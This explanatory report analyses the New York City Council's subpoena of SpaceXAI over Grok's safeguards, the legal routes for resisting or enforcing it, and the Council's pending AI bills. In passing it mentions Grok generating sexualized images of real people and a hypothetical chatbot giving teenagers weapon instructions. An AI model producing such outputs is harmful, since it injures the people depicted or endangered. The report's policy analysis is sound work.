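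Judges can also quash a subpoena to prevent harassment or because its demands are too broad. A New York court ruling recognizes both grounds, although it concerned testimony for an out-of-state lawsuit. The Council's list of subjects was broad, so SpaceXAI could have asked the judge to limit the hearing, for example to Grok's safeguards. That request would have had a better chance of succeeding than an attempt to avoid the hearing.

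Musk has made similar arguments before. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal judge ordered him to testify in a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation even though he had called the investigation harassing and its questions irrelevant.

#### Privilege and trade secrets

Privilege protects certain communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer. It lets a witness decline to answer particular questions, but doesn't excuse anyone from attending. SpaceXAI's witness could have refused to reveal what the company's lawyers had advised about Kim's lawsuit, but that advice would not have entitled her to withhold the number of people who work on safety. People can also refuse to answer questions when the answers might incriminate them, but American law does not give companies that right.

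In the Binghamton case, the charities objected that Massar's subpoenas would expose confidential information about the people they served. Lebous did not need to decide this, but he wrote that the objection was a good one and that he would have required the charities to redact the information if the subpoenas had been valid. A judge would probably have treated SpaceXAI's secrets the same way. If the Council asked how Grok's filters work, the company could explain in a closed session, or describe what the filters block without handing over the code.

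A court can occasionally cancel a subpoena completely because the information it seeks is confidential. In *Matter of Apex Fund Servs. (US), Inc. v Maffei*, an appeals court upheld the cancellation of a subpoena for information about a federal investigation of Apex, a company that handled investment funds. The information was irrelevant to the lawsuit, and federal rules generally keep such investigations private. SpaceXAI could have made a similar argument about any confidential dealings with the agencies investigating Grok, but not about the images themselves, many of which had been public on X.

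### Could SpaceXAI have gone to federal court first?

SpaceXAI could probably have challenged the subpoena in court if it had a believable claim that the subpoena itself violated a federal right. A recent US Supreme Court decision made such a challenge easier to bring, but winning it would have been much harder than bringing it.

The decision came from a New Jersey dispute over First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based nonprofit that serves women facing unplanned pregnancies. The state was investigating whether the nonprofit misled people to discourage abortions. In November 2023 Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, subpoenaed up to ten years of information, including donors' names, home addresses and employers, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion article *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026).

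First Choice wanted a federal court to hear its complaint, but no state court had yet ordered it to comply, so New Jersey could say that nothing had happened to the group. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains the justices' reasoning that the subpoena had already burdened the group's right to freedom of association, because donors would be less willing to give if the state might learn their names. This burden was enough of an injury to let the group sue.

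The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) called this a "new and potentially powerful tool" for people who receive government demands. Federal courts generally have to respect state court judgments, so a company that loses in state court may not get another chance in federal court. Under the new ruling, some companies can go to federal court before a state court decides their case.

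But the ruling did not cancel the New Jersey subpoena. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, warned clients that they still need facts showing concrete harm or an overly broad demand. WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears about* called the result a procedural victory. The American Civil Liberties Union also supported First Choice despite disagreeing with it about abortion, which suggests how sympathetic First Choice's complaint about donors was.

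SpaceXAI had no obvious equivalent, because the Council asked for a witness and, as far as press accounts show, did not demand anyone's name. Making a company manager discuss Grok's safeguards in public would not stop people from using it. The company would have had a much better case if the Council had demanded the names of users who had asked Grok about politics, since some of them might then have stopped asking.

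#### Political retaliation

SpaceXAI's other possible federal claim was that the Council had targeted it because of Musk's politics. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for their political speech. To win, the company would have had to show that the Council would not have issued the subpoena if not for Musk's speech.

SpaceX has made this kind of accusation before, in a lawsuit claiming that the California Coastal Commission, a state agency, had targeted it over Musk's political views. They reached a conditional settlement in April 2026 and filed its terms under seal, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency* (2026). The settlement did not establish that SpaceX was right, so it would have given the company little help in New York.

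The facts in New York were also unfavorable to SpaceXAI, because Menin had authorized subpoenas for three of its competitors too. The Council treated SpaceXAI much as it treated Google until Google changed its mind, though a Democrat questioning a company that Musk controls will always attract some suspicion. There is no report that SpaceXAI took the dispute to federal court.

### Could a New York judge give orders to a company in Texas?

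The Council would have had to show that it had delivered the subpoena properly and that the judge had power over the company (personal jurisdiction). Handing the papers to a receptionist at Starbase would not give a judge in Manhattan that power.

#### The banana case

The leading New York case on out-of-state companies began with a bribery investigation. In 1976 the Waterfront Commission was deciding whether to license five companies that loaded and unloaded ships. It suspected that their president, Irving Held, had taken $100,000 in cash from Standard Fruit, a shipping company, to get its bananas unloaded during a strike. Held had denied it under oath.

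Two Standard Fruit employees had testified about the money. Michael Cusimano told federal investigators that he made two cash payments of $50,000 to Held in New York City, and Harold Rolfes testified that he supplied the cash. The company let the commission question Cusimano in New Orleans but refused to send either man to the hearing, saying it would not "divert" them from their normal duties.

The commission subpoenaed Standard Fruit. After losing in the lower courts, the company sent another officer, Joseph Dreher, who knew almost nothing about the payments.

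Writing for the state's highest court in *Standard Fruit v. Waterfront*, Jasen (1977) ruled against the company. He reasoned that a corporation can act only through people, so a corporation doing business in New York must produce the officers and employees who know about the matter, even if they are outside the state or don't want to come. Standard Fruit also argued that it no longer controlled Cusimano, who had since retired. Jasen was not persuaded, partly because the company had given Cusimano early retirement and a larger pension than he was normally entitled to.

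The case helps the Council on more than geography. Jasen held that sending Dreher did not satisfy the subpoena, and that the commission could still demand other witnesses after questioning him. The Council could have argued by the same reasoning that Castillo Madrid's testimony did not satisfy its subpoena. SpaceXAI would have replied that the Council had agreed to accept Musk or another representative. It could also have pointed out that the commission was asking about a specific payment, whereas the Council had asked about AI safety in general, a subject no single employee knows everything about.

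#### Does SpaceXAI do enough business in New York?

*Standard Fruit* applies to companies "doing business in New York", but that phrase may cover fewer companies now than it did in 1977. In 2014 the US Supreme Court narrowed general jurisdiction, which is the power of a state's courts over a company for all purposes. It now usually exists only where a company is incorporated or has its head office, and for SpaceX both are in Texas.

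The Council would therefore have needed specific jurisdiction, which covers only disputes connected to what a company does in the state. A federal court in New York explained, in a ruling about the airline Lufthansa published on FindLaw, that a judge needs either general or specific jurisdiction before ordering an outsider to obey a subpoena.

New York courts can hear a case against an out-of-state person or company that "transacts any business within the state", and a single purposeful transaction can be enough, according to the National Law Review's *New York's Long-Arm Jurisdiction Extends its Reach*. The article discusses a 2023 dispute in which the state's highest court revived the state's lawsuit against a company called Vayu. Two lower courts had dismissed the suit because they thought Vayu's dealings with New York were too slight.

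SpaceXAI sells Grok subscriptions online, and some of the buyers surely live in New York. A question from the Council about images those customers could make would be closely connected to the company's business in the state, while a question about safety tests in Palo Alto would be less so. SpaceX's listing on Nasdaq would have added little, because selling shares in New York has nothing to do with Grok's safeguards.

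Companies with looser ties to New York have lost on this issue. *James v. Ifinex Inc* (2020), a New York Appellate Division case, arose from the attorney general's investigation of the companies behind the Bitfinex exchange and the digital currency tether. None was incorporated in the United States or had a central headquarters, and none had registered to receive legal papers in New York. Their lawyers accepted subpoenas by email and handed over some documents, but the companies later argued that they had not aimed any business at New York. The appeals court rejected the challenge, JD Supra reported.

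The comparison is imperfect because some of the people who ran those companies had worked in New York, and the attorney general was using a state law that gives her unusually broad power to investigate fraud. Still, the case shows why a company should be careful about cooperating first and objecting later. SpaceXAI answered the Council's subpoena before October 5, and the wording of that reply would determine whether it kept its right to object.

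A judge would probably have found that New York had jurisdiction over SpaceXAI for questions about how Grok works for people in the state. It was less certain that the subpoena could be validly served, because under older New York rulings, city bodies cannot serve subpoenas outside the state.

#### Would the same order bind Musk?

An order to SpaceXAI would not automatically have applied to Musk. Section 2-b of the Judiciary Law, *General powers of courts of record* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets New York courts subpoena "a person found in the state". The section doesn't cover council subpoenas, but it would be odd if a city council could summon someone in Texas when a New York judge could not.

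"Found in the state" is slightly broader than it appears. In *Chicoine v Koch* (2018), a case in New York's Appellate Division, a patient and his wife had sued Michael Mendola for medical malpractice, and he moved to South Carolina before the trial. They mailed a subpoena for him to his lawyers in Mineola, New York. The court ruled that he had to come even though he had moved, because he was already a party to the case and the court already had power over him.

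Musk was not a party to any lawsuit about the subpoena, and the Council's investigation was not itself a lawsuit. If the Council had petitioned a court against him by name, he could have argued that the judge had no power over him.

The Council's best reply would have been that New York's law also covers people who do business there "through an agent". It could have argued that SpaceXAI sells Grok in New York on Musk's behalf, because he controls about 82% of the votes at its parent company. This argument is weak, because a company's sales do not usually count as the personal business of the person who controls it. A judge would also have asked why the Council needed Musk when its subpoena allowed the company to send someone else.

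If Musk had visited New York City, most of this difficulty would have disappeared, because a process server could have handed him a new subpoena there. The subpoena would still have had to set a date, and he could have left the state before then, but he could no longer have said that the Council had never found him in New York.

#### Could the Council have asked a Texas court for help?

The Council could have tried to enforce the subpoena where Musk or the company was located. That would have been difficult, because courts are cautious about demands from officials in other jurisdictions.

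In 2019, a New York appeals court quashed a subpoena that the US Virgin Islands justice department had sent to American Express, because no court had been involved in issuing it. The Virgin Islands did not need a lawsuit under way, but a judge or court clerk there had to take some part, such as signing the subpoena, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2019). A Texas judge could easily reject a subpoena signed by the Speaker of the New York City Council for the same reason.

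The Council might have fixed this by getting a New York judge to sign the subpoena. In 1939, the chairman of one of its committees asked a judge to sign the subpoena to Herlands, the commissioner of investigation. It is less clear that a judge would sign one today for a witness outside New York.

Even with a judge's signature, the Council would have needed a court in the other state. Many states have adopted a uniform law that makes this quick. A lawyer files the subpoena with a local court, which issues its own version. Texas had not adopted the law by 2019, when a judge, in a ruling published by the New York courts, described the slower method, in which the New York court sends a formal request to someone in Texas with authority to issue a subpoena there. Texas may have simplified its procedure since. But these methods exist mainly to collect evidence for lawsuits, and the Council wanted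 a witness for a legislative hearing.

### The same refusal by a company and an executive

Suppose a Texas company called Lonestar makes a chatbot and has a sales office in Manhattan. The Council wants to know why the chatbot gave New York teenagers instructions for making a weapon. It subpoenas Lonestar and, separately, the company's chief executive, who lives in Austin and never goes to New York. Both ignore the subpoenas.

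The Council delivers Lonestar's subpoena to the Manhattan office and then asks a judge to enforce it. Lonestar objects that its engineers are all in Austin, but it must still produce employees who know the answers, because the questions concern a product it sells in New York. Having a New York office makes it harder to refuse on the ground that records or knowledge are elsewhere. In *Matter of B&M Kingstone, LLC v Mega Intl. Commercial Bank Co., Ltd* (2015), a New York court required a foreign bank's New York branch to supply information about accounts at its branches abroad. The bank had accepted state supervision in return for permission to operate, so its case for refusing was somewhat weaker than Lonestar's.

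The judge gives Lonestar 14 days to comply. If it sends a salesperson who has never seen the chatbot's safety tests, the Council can return to court and ask for an engineer. If it sends nobody, the judge can fine it for contempt. At $10,000 a day, a month of refusal would cost Lonestar $300,000, which the Council can try to collect from the company's bank account in Manhattan.

Suppose the Council served the chief executive with a subpoena at his home in Austin and he ignored it. The Council could ask the same judge to enforce it, but the judge would probably refuse, because the chief executive is not in New York and is not a party to any case there. If the judge ordered him to testify anyway, he could ignore that order too, and a New York sheriff couldn't go to Austin to get him. But he would risk arrest if he ever entered New York, even to change planes.

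The Council would do better to pursue the chief executive through Lonestar. If he personally approved the chatbot's answers about weapons, he is an officer who knows about the matter, and under *Standard Fruit* the company may have to produce him. Lonestar could instead offer the engineer who carried out his decision, and a judge might well accept that. But if the engineer testifies that only the chief executive knows why he made the decision, the Council can return to the judge and ask for him, and Lonestar pays the fines if he still stays in Austin.

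## Did the threat of court action bring the company in?

The threat of court action probably did bring SpaceXAI in, but largely because the company could comply so easily. Menin said on October 16 that it had taken "a subpoena and the threat of continued legal action" to get the company to testify, BKReader reported. SpaceXAI has not publicly explained its decision. The dates mostly support Menin's account, but the company had other reasons to testify, and Musk has resisted a stronger agency for much longer.

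### What the dates show

SpaceXAI ignored Menin's letter, replied to the subpoena but sent no one, and agreed to testify after the Council said it would go to court. The company cooperated a little more each time the legal pressure rose, as one would expect if Menin is right.

The company probably decided over the holiday weekend or earlier to testify, since IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) reported the decision at 7:52 a.m. New York time on October 13.

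The Council reversed the order of events, as did some of the press coverage. In its October 16 release, summarized in the New York City Council's *Press Releases*, the Council said it issued its "first subpoena on record against a private actor" after SpaceXAI missed the October 5 hearing.

The mistake affects how effective the subpoena appears. SpaceXAI disobeyed it, and later decided to come in only because of the prospect of going before a judge or something else that happened around October 5. The release describes the company as coming in promptly after the Council issued the subpoena.

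On the day of the hearing, Menin announced her plan to go to court. SpaceXAI's competitors testified that day, and its own absence became news. The threat, the comparison with competitors and the embarrassment came at the same time, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

### Other reasons to come

The dates do not fit very well with bad publicity, the obvious alternative explanation. The subpoena was in the news on September 28, and SpaceXAI still stayed away a week later. By October 13 the big hearing was over, and agreeing to another one, mostly about Grok, was likely to bring the company more bad publicity than staying quiet.

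By September 28, SpaceXAI also knew that its four competitors would attend the hearing, but not how it would go. Menin scolded the companies' witnesses for failing to quantify the risk of catastrophe, but the hearing did them little harm. SpaceXAI's lawyers may have watched and decided that a policy manager could safely testify too.

SpaceX had been a public company for only four months, and a court fight with New York City would have given investors another reason to worry. Some were already unhappy. In May, pension officials representing funds that together held more than $1 trillion objected to its governance plans, according to NYC Comptroller (2026). They could not outvote Musk, but they could sell their shares or decline to buy any. Investors had more reason to care about a lawsuit than about a missed hearing, which may be part of why the threat worked.

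The lawsuits over Grok's images and Devin Kim's firing gave SpaceXAI a reason to stay away, but they may also have made an early agreement attractive. If the Council had won in court, it could have asked the judge for a witness who knew how Grok's safeguards worked. By agreeing first, SpaceXAI could still choose its own witness.

SpaceXAI chose a government affairs manager as its witness. The manager's limited answers frustrated the Council but were fairly safe for the company, because a witness who knows little cannot reveal much. Appearing mainly meant some preparation and a day or two of bad press for SpaceXAI.

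Refusing would have exposed SpaceXAI to only about $100 in costs and penalties unless a judge ordered it to comply, so it can hardly have feared the fines. But a court case could have meant months of legal fees and a public ruling that discussed Grok's failures. Attending was a small burden, so even a modest threat could have been enough to bring the company in.

### What evidence would settle it?

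The reply SpaceXAI sent before October 5 would be the best evidence, because it would show whether the company had refused to testify or only asked for more time.

The messages between the two sides' lawyers from October 5 to 13 would also help, because they would show when SpaceXAI first offered a witness and whether it asked the Council to drop its court plans in return. The company's other requests would suggest what it was worried about. It might have asked for a closed session if it was worried about publicity, and would have tried to keep Kim's firing off the agenda if it was worried about his lawsuit. The Council should have copies of the messages and could publish them.

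### The Council's record

Other disputes give a rough idea of what happens with and without a subpoena.

| When | Whom the Council approached | What the Council did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Education Department | Subpoenaed an official | The department resisted, then testified |
| March 2023 | Police Department | Complained about a missed hearing | No subpoena |
| July 2026 | Education Department | Threatened a subpoena for contracts | Unclear |
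| August 2026 | Mayor's officials | Held the hearing without them | No subpoena by late August |
| August–November 2026 | Four prediction markets | Sent questions | Preliminary findings in November |
| September 2026 | Google and Anthropic | Authorized subpoenas | Both agreed to testify |
| September–October 2026 | SpaceXAI | Issued a subpoena, then threatened to sue | Testified |
| November 2026 | Ten college leaders | Sent letters | All agreed to testify |

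The closest match is from 2005, when the Council subpoenaed an education official to ask how the department was carrying out an anti-bullying law passed over Mayor Michael Bloomberg's veto. The administration objected but sent someone before the dispute reached a judge, according to City & State New York's *Why can't the City Council get the NYPD to show up*. SpaceXAI did much the same 21 years later. Several experts on the Council told the magazine in 2023 that they could not recall it forcing anyone to testify since 2005, though it had used subpoenas somewhat more often to get documents, such as the contract for a police robot dog in 2021.

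The police hearing in 2023 was about the Strategic Response Group, a unit that polices protests. The Council had already rescheduled it twice. The police department said it could not provide expert witnesses because of a lawsuit over its conduct at the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. *NYC council grills absent mayor's office over pied-à-terre tax rollout* reported that Mamdani's officials skipped an August 2026 hearing on his tax on second homes and also cited pending litigation.

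SpaceXAI also had lawsuits to worry about, but it came after being subpoenaed. The police and the mayor's officials, who faced no subpoena, stayed away. This comparison only slightly helps Menin's case, because a Speaker chooses whom to subpoena and may prefer targets who are likely to give in or whose anger will do her little political harm. For Menin, a Manhattan Democrat, a fight with Musk was much less of a political problem than a fight with the mayor.

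The inquiry into prediction markets, where customers bet on events such as elections and football games, suggests that some companies cooperate without a subpoena. In August, Menin sent Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan what White (2026) described as a lengthy list of questions. They had two weeks to respond, according to WNYC's *NYC Council is investigating prediction markets' marketing practices*.

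On November 24 the Council announced that Kalshi users aged 18 to 20 had net losses of $8.9 million (Tupikova, 2026, *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m*). That figure most likely came from Kalshi's own records, so the company probably handed over data. There is no report that the Council subpoenaed it. Menin has now asked executives from the industry to appear on December 14, according to the New York City Council. Their response will be a better comparison with SpaceXAI, since answering written questions is easier than testifying in public.

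In November, Menin also asked the leaders of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath about protecting students from sexual misconduct, and all ten agreed. What happened to SpaceXAI may have influenced them, but colleges with campuses in the city have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the Council.

### Why Speakers have held back

If the recipient of a subpoena doesn't comply, the Speaker may have to choose between suing and backing down. A former Council employee told City & State New York that a mayor's administration might play "a game of chicken" and wait to see whether the Council really wanted to sue. If the Council sued and lost, later witnesses could cite the ruling and refuse to comply more confidently.

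Subpoenaing city officials also makes it harder to work with the mayor. City & State reported that Menin and Mamdani were already heading to court in August over a Council law raising classroom aides' pay. When Mamdani's officials missed the tax hearing, Council Member Gale Brewer said members would send written questions first and take "the next step" only if they did not get answers.

The same former employee made a good argument against this caution: "You can't really lose a power you're not using." If Speakers never use subpoenas because they might lose, witnesses have little reason to fear one. By August, Menin had talked about the power for eight months without issuing a subpoena, and a company could reasonably have wondered whether she ever would.

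Alex Camarda, a policy adviser at the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, thinks a threat "can be more useful than the subpoena itself". He told City & State this after Menin threatened to subpoena the Education Department for contracts the Council had spent months requesting. He sees subpoenas as a last resort, but prefers that the Council use them rather than keep passing laws that make agencies write reports.

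Google and Anthropic support Camarda's argument, since both agreed to testify before the Council served them. SpaceXAI supports it less clearly, because it gave in only when the Council threatened to sue. Still, his reasoning also applies to the lawsuit. It is uncertain whether the Council can force a witness to appear before all 51 members, and a judge might have ruled against Menin on that question. By settling, she got her witness and kept the question out of court.

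SpaceXAI had its own reason to avoid a ruling, because one might have made the Council's next subpoena harder to resist. Both sides therefore stood to gain from an agreement, even if neither was confident of winning.

### Musk and the SEC

Musk let an earlier subpoena dispute go to a judge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was investigating how he bought Twitter stock before he took over the company in 2022. Investors who bought 5% or more of a company had to disclose the purchase within 10 days. *Elon Musk Agrees to Testify in SEC's Twitter-Buyout Probe* (Feeley, 2024) reports that the SEC wanted to know whether Musk had broken the law by disclosing his 9.2% stake late.

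After Musk had testified twice, the SEC received thousands of new documents and wanted to question him again. He agreed to a date in September 2023 but did not appear. He called the investigation harassing and argued that the SEC employee who issued the subpoena had no authority to do so, because no president, court or department head had appointed that person. SpaceXAI could have raised a similar objection to Menin signing a subpoena without a committee vote.

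In February 2024, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler enforced the SEC's subpoena of Musk and gave the two sides a week to agree on a time and place, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's 'baseless and harassing' claims against SEC swatted by judge* (2024). Musk planned to appeal but dropped that plan on May 30, nearly four months after the order, and agreed to answer questions for five hours.

Even then, Musk skipped a session with the SEC to go to a rocket launch. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk Agrees to Meet SEC After Ditching Meeting for Rocket Launch* (2024) reported that in late September his lawyers assured a judge he would attend the following week.

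| | SEC and Musk | Council and SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| From missed appearance to agreement | At least eight months | Eight days at most |
| From missed appearance to testimony | More than a year | 11 days |
| Did a judge order testimony? | Yes | No |
| Who had to testify? | Musk | Any representative |

The Council got testimony just 18 days after its subpoena. The SEC had much more power, because it can subpoena witnesses anywhere in the country and ask a federal judge to enforce the order. It had even offered to question Musk in Texas, where he lives. If the threat of court were enough by itself, the SEC should have gotten its testimony sooner than the Council did.

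But the SEC can also sue the people it investigates, which gave Musk a reason to resist. SpaceXAI had no such reason to resist the Council, which could embarrass the company and pass laws but could not charge Musk with breaking securities law. The SEC also wanted Musk's own account of his trades, so he could not send a manager in his place.

SpaceX has fought a subpoena in court as well. After a job applicant complained in May 2020 that the company had discriminated against him because he was not a US citizen, the Justice Department demanded hiring records that show employees' citizenship status. SpaceX did not hand them over, so the department asked a judge to order their release. dot.LA's *SpaceX Will Have to Explain Why It's Blocking a Federal Subpoena* reports that the judge wanted to know how the company would prove that complying was too burdensome.

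Musk and SpaceX do not always give in when someone threatens to take them to court. The Council probably succeeded because it asked the company only to send one representative of its choosing to one hearing. If Menin had insisted that Musk himself appear, the same threat would more likely have led to a long court case, which she might have lost.

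## What can the Council do after the testimony?

The Council can write laws based on what it heard, but it cannot punish SpaceXAI for giving poor answers. Section 29 of the Charter lets the Council make SpaceXAI explain how Grok works. It doesn't let the Council order changes to Grok, or fine the company because Menin was able to make a sexualized image of herself with it. To do either, the city needs a law that sets a rule and a penalty. By early December 2026, the Council had heard testimony on ten AI bills and had apparently passed none of them.

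A bill needs 26 of the 51 members' votes to pass, normally after a committee has approved it. The mayor then has 30 days to sign or veto it, and if he does neither, it becomes law. The Council can override a veto with 34 votes.

A quicker option is to send the Council's transcripts to an agency that already has the power to act. The city's consumer agency can pursue businesses that mislead their customers, and the state attorney general has similar powers. There is no report that the Council has done this with SpaceXAI's testimony.

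### What has happened since October 16?

The Riverdale Press reported that De La Rosa promised follow-up letters and "additional legislation and advocacy" after the hearing. No letter or reply has become public, but the companies may have answered privately, and the Council would have little reason to announce a cooperative reply. Letters would be a good way to ask the questions Castillo Madrid could not answer, such as how many people now work on safety and what SpaceXAI's safety team found when it looked into Menin's image. If SpaceXAI ignored the letters, the Council could subpoena the records.

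The bills have not advanced either. *Recent Legislation Changes* (2026), from the Council-tracking website intro.nyc, lists the Council's actions on bills from October 30 to November 24 and does not include the AI package. The only new bill for De La Rosa's committee in that period proposed a pilot program for young content creators. The Council's calendar through December 17, also on intro.nyc, shows no further hearing on the package, though the health and hospitals committees plan to discuss AI in health care on December 11.

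Two months without action is normal for the Council. On November 12 it passed Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, which stops companies from using New Yorkers' personal data and algorithms to set individual prices, according to the New York City Council. Judging by its number, that bill was between six and nine months old when it passed. The AI bills can remain pending until the current session ends in 2029, and as Speaker, Menin largely decides when they come to a vote.

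### The main bills

The table covers five of the ten bills. All five were on the agenda on October 5, and the Council has not voted on any of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Whom it would bind | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Require outside validation and a kill switch | Businesses that sell or deploy AI models in the city, and their validators | $25,000 per instance |
| 2603 | Require disclosures about AI tools and ban misleading safety claims | AI companies | Unclear |
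| 2600 | Let people sue when someone exploits weak safeguards to harm them | AI companies | Damages |
| 2605 | Pay whistleblowers part of the fines the city collects | The city | None, since it creates a reward |
| 504 | Block fake media of officials and candidates who object | Owners of AI generators | Up to $2,500 per depiction |

The remaining bills include rules for chatbots and for reporting AI incidents, judging by the objections Tomkowitz (2026) submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. He also mentions emergency planning and protection for employees who report dangers.

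The four-digit numbers, 2605 and those near it, are most likely temporary, because the Council's regular bill numbers had only reached about 1200 by late November. Searching for them may therefore turn up nothing. In June, for example, a committee considered a police bill numbered T2026-2052, according to Hearing Hearings, a site that summarizes Council hearings. BKReader reported in October that Menin had introduced the whistleblower bill, so it probably has a permanent number by now.

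#### Third-party approval

Bill 2602 has the widest reach. According to *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?*, Chowdhury's (2026) article for the startup news site AlleyWatch, a validator would assess a model's data quality, bias, outputs, privacy and security, plus anything else that Cyber Command, the city's cybersecurity office, chose to require. The business and the validator would both face the $25,000 penalty. Menin has said that the penalty would apply to each agent in a swarm of AI agents working together, so a swarm of 1,000 could cost a company $25 million.

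This bill might not have prevented Menin's image. A validator could examine Grok's data, bias and security without asking it to undress someone, unless Cyber Command added that test. A kill switch wouldn't help much either, because it turns off a whole system, and Grok's problem was that it responded badly to one kind of request.

Chowdhury worries that the word "deploying" could cover businesses that merely use AI products. A Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant might count as deploying the underlying model and owe $25,000, even though it can't inspect that model, let alone get it certified. The Council could fix this by exempting ordinary customers. Chowdhury also asks who would certify the validators, which the bill apparently doesn't specify.

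Updates are a harder problem because developers change their models frequently. If each update needed new validation, New Yorkers would often be using old versions. Without that requirement, a company could get approval for a cautious model and then loosen its safeguards.

Tomkowitz objects that the bill treats low-risk software much like the most powerful systems, and that businesses can't estimate the cost of standards nobody has written. Both are good points. He would limit the obligations to high-risk uses and replace mandatory approval with risk assessments and documentation. But a company that documents its own risks is still largely judging itself, and after the hearings the Council's members were unwilling to rely on that.

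A small company would also find compliance harder than Google would. Chowdhury expects startups to block New York customers or delay their launches in the city rather than move away, since the rules depend on where a company sells its product, not where its office is. Blocking or delaying seems plausible for a company with 14 employees and a few local customers, but less likely for Grok or ChatGPT, whose owners would lose customers in a city of more than eight million people.

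#### Disclosures and lawsuits

Bill 2603 would make companies disclose certain information about their AI tools and would ban false or misleading claims about safety. For example, if SpaceXAI told customers about its "strict controls" while Grok was producing sexualized images of real people within seconds, the city could ask it to prove the claim or pay a penalty. The bill probably wouldn't cover what Castillo Madrid told the Council, because sworn testimony to a legislature is not advertising.

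Bill 2600 fits the complaints about Grok better than the other bills do. It would let people sue an AI company for foreseeable harm when a third party exploits the company's failure to keep reasonable safeguards. A New Yorker whose classmate used Grok to digitally undress her in a photograph could sue SpaceXAI, and the company could no longer get out of the case just by blaming the classmate. She would still have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable. The many complaints since January would help her show that the harm was foreseeable.

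The Chamber opposes this right to sue because it could encourage speculative lawsuits. It might, since "reasonable safeguards" is a vague phrase and judges would need years to settle what it means. The right is also worth little against a company that can't pay. When Menin asked the four companies on October 5 whether they had liability insurance for catastrophic risks, none could confirm that it did, EPIC reported.

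#### Rewards for whistleblowers

Chen reported that Menin argues whistleblowers revealed the dangers of AI and deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard". Bill 2605 deals with the reward. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described it as a pilot program and the first of its kind in the country.

The whistleblower would get a percentage of the fines or penalties that the city recovers. Public descriptions of the bill do not give the percentage, so the example below uses one from the city's program on idling trucks. Residents who report a truck get 25% of the fine if the city handles the case. *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (Streetsblog NYC, 2024) described a proposal to halve the program's rates, which suggests that residents who prosecuted the case themselves got 50%.

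Suppose the Council passes both 2602 and 2605. A company sells an AI scheduling tool to 40 shops in the city without getting it validated, and one of its engineers reports this.

1. The city counts each sale as one instance, so the fine is 40 × $25,000, or $1,000,000.
2. The company contests the fine, and the city settles for $600,000.
3. The engineer's share depends on the money recovered, not on the original fine. At 25%, she gets $150,000 and the city keeps $450,000.

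She would get $75,000 at 12.5% and $300,000 at 50%. If the company went bankrupt before paying anything, she would get nothing.

The definition of an instance matters as much as the percentage. If the city treated the 40 sales as a single violation, the fine would be $25,000 and the engineer's share at most $6,250, which is not much for someone risking her career. If it counted every time a shop used the tool, the reward could run into the millions, and she might be tempted to wait a few months to report while the violations added up.

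A reward also depends on someone having broken a law. Kim, the former SpaceXAI engineer, says he warned his bosses that Grok could help people make weapons. Bill 2605 alone would have paid him nothing for that, because no city law sets safety standards for such a model. If the Council also passed 2603, an engineer who could prove that a company lied to customers about its safety tests might collect a reward.

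The idling program suggests that rewards work, at least for simple violations. Complaints grew from a few thousand to more than 100,000 in a few years. The AI program would produce far fewer reports, because anyone with a phone can film a truck but only a few employees know what happened in a safety test. The Council could also drop the payment from Menin's bill if members find it distasteful. In 2023 it dropped a 25% payment from a bill on reporting illegally parked cars, according to Streetsblog NYC's *‘Citizen Reporting’ Bill Moves Forward, But Without the Bounty* (2023).

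#### Fake images of politicians

Intro 504 (the Council calls bills "introductions") is older than the rest of the package. Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced it on January 29, after a similar bill expired with the previous session in 2025. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), the Committee of the Whole has "laid over" the bill, or put off a vote on it.

An elected official or candidate would first write to the owner of an AI generator to refuse permission for fake audio, photos or videos of them. The owner would then have to stop users from making any. Breaking this rule would be a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction. The official could also ask a judge for an order against the owner.

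The bill exempts media processed by a third party that the owner can't control. The exemption could cover a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. If it also covered ordinary users typing requests into Grok, the bill would apply to almost nothing.

Menin could use Intro 504 to stop Grok from making images like the one she described on October 16, but most women could not because they have never run for office. The lawsuits over Grok's images include private people and children, and the bill would not help them. Williams is trying to solve a different problem. She told the Council that AI threatens public trust because it can show officials saying or doing things they never did.

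### Does a city have the power to pass these laws?

New York's constitution gives cities home rule, which includes the power to pass local laws on the safety, health and well-being of their people. Most of the AI package fits within that power. But a local law can't conflict with a general state law. It is also invalid if the state has reserved regulation of the whole subject for itself, even when a business could obey both sets of rules.

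Menin points out that the city already regulates barbershops and nail salons, Gioino reported. Chowdhury replies that a barbershop has an address in the city, while a model may come from California and run on computers in another state. That difference is real, but the city often sets rules for goods made elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the affected pigs. New York would have a similar argument for a rule about what businesses may sell in the city, but a weaker one for telling engineers in Palo Alto how to train a model.

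#### The RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to meet safety and transparency obligations, and it created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

It is unclear whether the RAISE Act bars city rules on the same subject. California's similar law, SB 53, expressly overrides new local rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks. If the RAISE Act has a similar clause, it could block much of 2602 for companies such as OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Rules on deepfakes, chatbots and misleading advertising would probably still be allowed, because they don't address catastrophic risks.

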